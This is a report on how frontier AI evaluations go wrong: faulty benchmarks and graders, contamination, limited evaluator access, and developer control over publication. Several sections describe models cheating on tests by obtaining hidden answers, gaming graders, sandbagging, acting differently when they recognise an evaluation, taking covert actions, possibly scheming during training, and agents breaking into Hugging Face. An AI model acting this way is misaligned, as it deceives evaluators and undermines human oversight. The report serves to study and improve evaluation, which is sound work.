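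OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew this advice in a later post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks more closely, so any broken ones among them would raise the total. But because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, it is unclear how often they would have found fault with an ordinary task.

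Models can pass some broken tasks. If they couldn't, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Even without those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark has unfair tests or faulty instructions by the engineers' count, which would limit scores to about 75% if no model could pass them. Models must therefore pass some of these tasks, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix.

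OpenAI ran both audits itself, with help from experienced software engineers, and reports no check by another organisation. The company has an interest in the result because its models' failures can be blamed on faulty tests. However, the first audit also found faults in a set that OpenAI had assembled.

### Wrong answers in mathematics and physics

Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, its set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, so the error rate it found applies to the whole benchmark. In May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and the revised version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

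Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator page that relays Epoch's posts. The formula predicts this if the errors affect all models about equally. Epoch audited its own benchmark and mentions no outside check of the corrections. Most people would find the corrections difficult to check, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

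Physics tests had even larger problems with scoring. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a preprint by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, regraded answers from six benchmarks. One was PHYBench, which has public solutions for 100 of its 500 questions. Of those 100, 56 had no accepted answer after up to five attempts. The researchers attributed 13 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 40 to the automatic grader and only 3 to the model.

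PHYBench's grader can give partial credit, but the researchers accepted only answers that received full marks, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as a failure. After they corrected the grading and removed the 13 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Most of this increase came from correcting the grading. The number of questions Sol solved at least once in four attempts rose from 34 of 100 to 83 of 87, and it would still be 83 of 100 if the removed questions counted as failures.

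Physicists examined 250 answers marked wrong across the six benchmarks and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. This is strong evidence that the original scores were too low. But rechecking only rejected answers can't lower a score, because any wrong answers that the graders accepted still count as correct. The audit also covered only text problems with checkable answers, so the high scores don't show that a model can do open-ended physics research.

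### Checking the grader against people

Many evaluators use a language model as a judge when answers vary too much for simple matching. Zhu and colleagues recommend first measuring the judge's accuracy, consistency with itself and agreement with people. In WebArena, a test of website use, the judge marked an empty reply correct when the reference answer was "N/A".

An overall agreement rate can hide a bad judge. If people find 90 of 100 answers wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 90% of the time. It is better to measure *a* and *f* separately, by having people grade both answers that the judge accepted and answers that it rejected. The evaluator can then rearrange the formula to estimate the true success rate:

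*c* = (*S* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones, and a model scores 50%. The model's true success rate is then (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 60%. If the 80% comes from 50 correct answers, its 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%, and the corrected score could be from about 52% to 70%, even ignoring other sources of error. The judge's two rates may also differ between models. A judge checked on an older model's short answers may do worse on a newer model's longer ones, so the human-graded sample should include answers from the model under test.

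### Passing without solving the task

Zhu and colleagues looked for faults in ten benchmarks for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. They found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. The table gives some of the effects they measured, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 too high |
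| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests try too few kinds of input | About 31 too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | Scoring looks for a trace of an attack without checking that it worked | 32.5 too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Lenient text matching and an unchecked judge | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome browser tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |

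The tau-bench figure is the score of an agent that returns empty responses, so it doesn't mean that every real model's score was 38 points too high. The result is still damaging because the empty agent beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Evaluators can catch many such faults with little effort by checking that an agent that does nothing fails every task and that a known correct solution passes.

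### Answers the model has already seen

A model may pass a test because the tasks or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI checked for it on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much. The results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

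Contamination helps a model most when the tests are unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced the parameter. A programmer who knew the project well might have remembered that too, so this is weaker evidence of contamination than reciting a fix word for word. Either way, passing such a problem depends heavily on knowing the project's history. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible.

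### How often models cheat

Looking up an answer during a test is a form of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish it from grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the scoring. They used an AI tool to search old transcripts from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body where they work. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.1% of runs and by grader gaming in at least 0.2%.

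CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has an 86% chance of seeing no cheating. Even if 4.8% of runs involve cheating, the chance of seeing none is about 9%.

Cheating can also change the ranking of models, because some cheat much more than others. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cheating rates range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates won't carry over directly to other tests, where there may be fewer opportunities to cheat. But suppose one model solves 60% of tasks without cheating and passes 10% of the rest by cheating, while another solves 55% and passes 30% of the rest by cheating. The first scores 64% and the second 68.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

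### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. A time-horizon evaluation includes about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR has also tried to remove opportunities to cheat. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, most of those it changed or removed were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored.

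OpenAI reports that human review cut GPT-5.4's time horizon from roughly 13 hours to about 6. In that case, reviewers could reject the successes that came from cheating and still have a usable estimate.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

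| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This gives the model no credit for work it didn't do, but may understate its capability if it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as success. The right figure depends on how many of the four attempts would have succeeded without cheating, which is unknown.

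Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Those tasks are the most informative about a strong model, because it solves nearly all the short ones. Without them, METR had little evidence to cap the estimate, and its upper limit rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the model also cheats more on tasks it can't solve, leaving out those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimate too high.

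METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capability. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest and is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Each figure also depends on how much of the cheating METR detected. The harness prompts and the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup could have produced different estimates for the same model.

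METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In a post that OpenAI had to approve, METR concluded that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

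This evidence is less direct than a successful measurement would have been. The developer supplied the scores, which may be faulty, and a trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it. But the conclusion is much less precise than a time horizon. METR didn't need to know whether Sol's horizon was 11 hours or 40 to doubt that it could run an entire AI research programme without people.

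## Limits on access to models, information and time

METR had to trust the benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol. More staff or computing power wouldn't have changed that, because an outside evaluator can examine only what the developer makes available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

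### Three levels of access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its outputs, as ordinary customers can. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access some things that customers rarely get: the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), checkpoints saved during training, a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse, and a switch for the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers.

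Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

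The information developers share varies just as widely. A developer might reveal only the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) and a list of safeguards, or share full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table adds an example of a conclusion each level can support and one it can't.

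| Level | Access and information | Time | Can support | Can't support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and basic information | At least 20 business days | The model can do the tasks it really solved | Fine-tuning would not reveal more |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, filter responses and a description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Fine-tuning with this data did not reveal the capability | The model's internals show no sign of concealment |
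| AL3 | Also activations, gradients, full internal reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | The developer's public claims match its internal reports | No method could reveal the capability |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. They think developers could already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

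One kind of access often can't replace another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves. An evaluator with only black-box access may never type that trigger, even with a full description of the training data. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so it helps little when an evaluator has only a few days.

### What each missing item hides

When a model gives no useful answer to a dangerous question, it may not know the answer, its training may have led it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked a correct answer. All three can produce a score of zero. An evaluator who can switch off the filters and query a helpful-only version of the model can distinguish these causes. Without that access, the score applies only to the product with its safeguards on.

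Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user may send in a given period, reduce the number of times an evaluator can run a task. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 2% of the time and a limit allows ten attempts a day. An evaluator with five days has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, as in the earlier example of 50 runs, while an evaluator with twenty days has a 98% chance. The evaluator with five days is therefore much more likely to report that the same model can't do the task.

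Token probabilities can partly make up for a small sample. If a model gives a particular one-token answer with a probability of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but could read its probability directly if token probabilities were available. This works well for multiple-choice questions but much less well for a long hacking task, because the evaluator can't list in advance all the sequences of actions that would succeed.

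The chain of thought can show why an attempt failed. A model may have misread the question, or found the right answer and then decided not to give it. An evaluator who sees only the wrong final answer can't distinguish either case from a lack of ability.

The version evaluators test may also differ from the one people use. Developers sometimes keep training a model while outsiders test it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the version of GPT-5.5 it assessed as "a representative final checkpoint", and readers have to accept that description. Further training could have added capabilities or suppressed them, so the results could understate or overstate what the released model can do.

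### What METR took on OpenAI's word

METR was unusually open about its dependence on OpenAI in its report on the company's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). It projected from the past trend that OpenAI's models would reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was considering, such as AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold.

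That conclusion rested on several assumptions as well as on the test results. METR listed them beside OpenAI's statements in support.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|
| Training had not made METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or tampering | The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in training compute, and the model's reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR assumed |
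| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence or safety work | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions |
| The 20-hour upper limit was reasonable | OpenAI had shared relevant confidential information |

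METR states that it assumed these claims were true and did not verify them independently. It did run some checks of its own, such as trying OpenAI's Codex harness. The estimated horizon with that harness was less than an hour, so using it would not have raised the score. But METR couldn't rule out that OpenAI had a better tool it had not shared.

In another check, METR read the model's reasoning and found no evidence of sandbagging. This is reassuring only if training hadn't taught the model to keep thoughts about sandbagging out of its reasoning, and METR's only evidence that it hadn't was a statement from OpenAI.

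If some of the statements were false, the time horizon would still describe how the model performed in METR's setup. But the claim about low risk would have less support, because METR used the statements to argue that it hadn't missed a much greater capability. Readers can't check the confidential information behind the 20-hour limit.

### A week instead of a month

According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Elsewhere in the paper they give the period as one week, the same as they report for Claude Sonnet 4. These evaluations fell short of AL1 on time alone.

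In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and try simple prompts, which is enough to find obvious vulnerabilities. That leaves little time to design a new test, build a harness for an unfamiliar model or rerun tasks that failed for technical reasons. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation alone. A week of testing can therefore show that particular tests found no dangerous capability, but it can't give much confidence that a more careful search would also have found none.

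Short deadlines usually make a model look less capable, because the evaluator hasn't had time to find a good setup. They can also make it look more capable if nobody has time to read the successful runs and discover that the model cheated.

Longer evaluations take more of a developer's staff time and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. A longer evaluation also makes it more likely that the tested version will be out of date by release. An evaluator could therefore do most of the work on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

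### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Its Appendix 3 covers validity, reproducibility, elicitation, access and time.

It asks for elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Evaluations must at least match what relevant misusers could get out of the model and how people are likely to use it, including similar harnesses and tools. Testing a coding model without the tools its customers have would fall short of this, even if the simpler setup made models easier to compare.

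Evaluation teams should have "adequate" access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, gradients, token scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data and past results, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores.

The code requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. Although Charnock and colleagues describe 20 business days as a requirement, the code gives it as an example, saying that at least that long "is appropriate for most" risks and methods. A developer that allows one week could still argue that its case is an exception.

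These provisions apply to outside evaluators as well as the developer's own teams. Under the code, developers should appoint qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. If they find nobody, they have to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave much open to interpretation, so the code doesn't clearly entitle outside evaluators to white-box access.

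### How deeper access has changed results

The argument for looking inside models goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary of that paper by Apollo Research, one of the groups involved, argues that white-box methods justify more confidence because they can show why a model behaves as it does. Another reason to look inside models is that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Che and colleagues (2025) on openly available models, in which changing a model's internals helped to uncover harmful behaviour that prompts had missed.

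The benefit of access beyond prompts varies between models. When Niyigaba and colleagues told models to underperform, an evaluator limited to prompts would have missed most of Mistral-24B's hidden ability, but would have lost nothing with Qwen3-32B. An evaluator can't know beforehand which case applies.

Access can also change findings about a model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of o3. Removing its thoughts about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another test, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These opposite effects make it less likely that the changes came only from the disruption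 of editing the model's reasoning. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have measured the 13.2% rate but could not have discovered the higher one.

Even an evaluator who can read the chain of thought may miss evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned this awareness in 0.8% of cases, while probes of its activations found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5%. The 6.5% is an estimate, because probes are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity and can be wrong. It also doesn't establish that the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In separate experiments on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

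These cases show that deeper access can change a result substantially, but they don't show how often it does. Apollo selected its examples to argue for more access, so it had less reason to include cases where looking inside the model changed nothing.

### Security, staff and secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its filters will learn how to get around them, and a leak of that knowledge could help attackers. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators often work for several competing developers, so they may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Setting up safe access also takes time from staff who may never have done it.

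Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. A developer can let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface while keeping the model's weights on its own servers. It can issue temporary accounts, limit each person's access to what they need and keep a record of what they do. It can also appoint one employee to coordinate the evaluation, and agree on standard terms to avoid negotiating each evaluation from the beginning.

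Keeping information on the developer's machines and limiting how much can leave protects some secrets better than others. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. These controls protect the first kind fairly well, but an evaluator can remember and repeat the second, for which the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and security firms already work under such agreements, which suggests that the problem is manageable, though a leaked training method could be worth far more than most of the information they see.

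Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to protect their private test questions, since a leak could lead to contamination. Under the EU's code, developers should not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could keep each side's material hidden from the other, but they require all parties to be online at the same time. Privacy tools of this kind also generally need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

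### Old models in academic research

Most academic researchers have no special arrangement with a developer and test whichever models they can get and afford. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far these models are behind the best available. The audit first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from its September revision.

The audit searched the research database OpenAlex for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. The audit then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured model strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5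 a score of 150.

The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap comes from using old models, and some from using a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini, when a stronger model from the same family was already available.

The headline figure is less certain than the number of papers suggests, because most papers don't say when the tests took place. The audit had to estimate those dates, and if its estimates are too late, it will overstate the gap. In the 746 papers that state a date and test a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing current models, so the true gap for the whole set could lie between the two figures. Both figures show that the typical paper tested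 a model behind the best available, but the size of the gap differs considerably between them.

Testing an old model isn't a problem if the paper's claim is about that model, but the audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" can't tell that the researchers tested a small model without tools, and will probably underestimate what the best current models can do. Papers often omit settings too. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% report whether it was on.

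Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. They also didn't test why researchers chose the models they did. Cost and limited access are plausible reasons, but some researchers may have needed an older model to compare with earlier work.

### Problems that arise before the final checkpoint

An evaluator who gets the newest model before its release may still be too late to catch harm that happens during development. In July 2026, according to METR, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that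 external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

A test run after a model has caused harm can't prevent that harm, however good the test is. Earlier access would make prevention possible but wouldn't guarantee it, because evaluators would still need a test that gave the model a similar opportunity to misbehave. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, who would work inside the developer with the same access as its employees.

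Apollo's July post on training runs gives a second argument, about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer doesn't want. A scheming model would pass a final test if it was good at choosing when to behave well and nobody understood its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Its tendencies might have been visible halfway through training, before it learned to hide them. Apollo thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain. Nobody has yet found a scheming model outside experiments, so the idea can't be tested on a real case.

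Developers could also hide a problem without intending to. Suppose each time a model's reasoning contains something alarming, its developer adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many of them the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while its behaviour stays the same. The final checkpoint would look fine, and an evaluator would need a record of the corrections to judge how much to trust it.

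Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions during training. It suggests starting with tests that evaluators write and developers run on their own checkpoints. Later, a developer could share only the training data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently, or data from an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value. Because this work can be done during training, Apollo expects it not to delay releases.

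The final checkpoint is still the right one to test when the claim is about what the released model can do. The EU's code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, it asks only for lighter tests that needn't meet the standards in Appendix 3. AISI suggests testing whenever a model in training surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after release if the developer adds tools or allows fine-tuning. For instance, a model that was safe to release without web search may need another evaluation once the developer adds it.

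## Independence and the terms of an outside audit

Developers usually give outside evaluators access under a contract, and the contract may limit what the evaluators can test and publish. Even an evaluator with excellent access may therefore have to leave much of what it learns out of its public report.

An evaluator's dependence on a developer can change what readers learn in four ways. The developer may choose what the evaluator tests, for example by offering one model and not another. It may supply facts the evaluator can't check, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It may control what the evaluator publishes. And an evaluator that needs the developer for future access or income may skip an awkward test or soften a conclusion without anyone asking it to.

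An auditor's dependence on the developer can alter the measurement or only the reporting, and the remedy differs. If a developer withholds the strongest version of a model, the score is too low, and publishing every transcript won't correct it. Disclosure alone would correct readers' understanding if the developer allowed every test but blocked publication of the worst result, because the measurements would still be sound.

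Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a small example of altered reporting. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's speed-up of Anthropic's research as significant but less than twofold, while a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The measurements were the same in both versions, and the public wording was defensible, but it left readers with a different impression.

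### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

Developers could test unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena without publishing the results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to publish a score that is too high.

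The size of this error is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests *n* equally good variants and publishes the best score. If the scores have independent, roughly normal errors with standard error σ, then

average error of the published score = *e*(*n*) × σ

where *e*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of ten equally good variants would score about 17 points too high on average. This is the same effect as choosing the best of ten prompts on a fixed set of questions, except that here readers don't know how many attempts there were.

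Variants usually differ somewhat in quality, so part of the top scorer's advantage is real. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation τ, the top score exceeds the average quality by *e*(*n*) × √(τ² + σ²), and the share of this excess due to error is σ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are both 11 points, the top score among ten variants is 24 points above the average, of which 12 are real and 12 are error, so the developer has found a better model but overstates its advantage.

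A developer would usually prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Publishing only the lowest of ten results would make the model look 1.54 standard errors less capable than it is. The same would happen if a developer commissioned ten outside evaluations and published only the most reassuring one.

### The operators' reply

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with 95% intervals of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

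Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. A margin of 21 points corresponds to a standard error of about 11, so the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 15. But selective publication exploits this noise. A developer who published only the score of 1,069 would gain 8 or 9 points over the average of the two copies without improving the model.

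In another trial, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the versions probably did differ in quality. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and choosing the better of these two would have improved the model people got.

Arena is also right to object to the paper's simulated effects. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the formula above, the standard deviation of scores would have to be 65 points for the first gain and 27 for the second. Arena says the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates an error of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the formula if the standard error is about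 5 points.

The error also shrinks as new votes arrive after the release, because nobody selected the model for doing well on those. If a score combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 fresh ones, about half the original error remains. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A fixed benchmark can't be corrected this way, because running the same questions again produces little new evidence.

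The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Arena answers that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can test privately, and that large companies submit more variants because they build more models. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. Even if every developer had the same opportunity, one that tested 27 models would gain more from selection than one that submitted a single model.

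Arena publishes results only for publicly available models, so the scores of rejected variants normally stay hidden. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a few private variants at once, such as three. Even publishing just the number of variants would let readers estimate the selection error.

### Developers' own scores, checked by Epoch

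Developers' published scores can still be accurate. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight leading models, one from each developer, released between 2023 and 2025, and found no statistically significant differences. It also found no evidence that developers had inflated their scores by taking the most common of many answers to each question.

Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. Developers reported higher scores than Epoch did for six of the other seven models. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could explain it. But both sides used the same questions, which removes some of the noise that Epoch's standard errors include.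 The developers' scores may therefore have a small upward bias, though the data show no sign of a large one.

Epoch's result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues. Epoch checked whether the scores that developers chose to publish were accurate, while selective disclosure concerns the scores they left out. GPQA is also a public benchmark, and Epoch could run all eight models, so exaggeration would have been easy to detect. An outsider can't check scores this way when the test is private and the model is unreleased.

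### Keeping tests from the developer

When evaluators test a model through the developer's service, the developer's computers receive every prompt, so even private test questions could end up in training data.

Developers who serve their own models on Chatbot Arena receive all the prompts sent to those models, so testing private variants there also gives them more data. Singh and colleagues examined the possible effect of this data by training models on different amounts of it. As Arena data rose from zero to 70% of the training mixture, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts resembling those on the leaderboard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the models had mainly learned to do well on Arena-style prompts.

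Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is weak evidence about the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard, but that figure comes from comparing models in general, and the correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena's prompts. The experiment is better evidence that seeing the test data helps than it is of how many points this adds on Arena.

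Closer access can make it harder to protect the evaluator's privacy, which is half of what Bucknall and colleagues call mutual privacy. An evaluator who works on the developer's laptops and inside its systems learns more about the model, but has fewer places to keep tests hidden from the developer.

### What METR disclosed about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how control over publication works in practice. OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, a May 2026 exercise with four developers.

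METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the review was for confidential information, not for conclusions about safety, and that "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone". But METR notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

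METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI didn't rewrite the findings, since METR would risk its reputation by lying. But an evaluator who knows that the developer will review a draft may leave out a difficult passage from the start, and the statement can't rule that out. OpenAI's contractual right to block was also stronger than the informal understanding, so OpenAI could have relied on it if a later evaluation had found something much more damaging.

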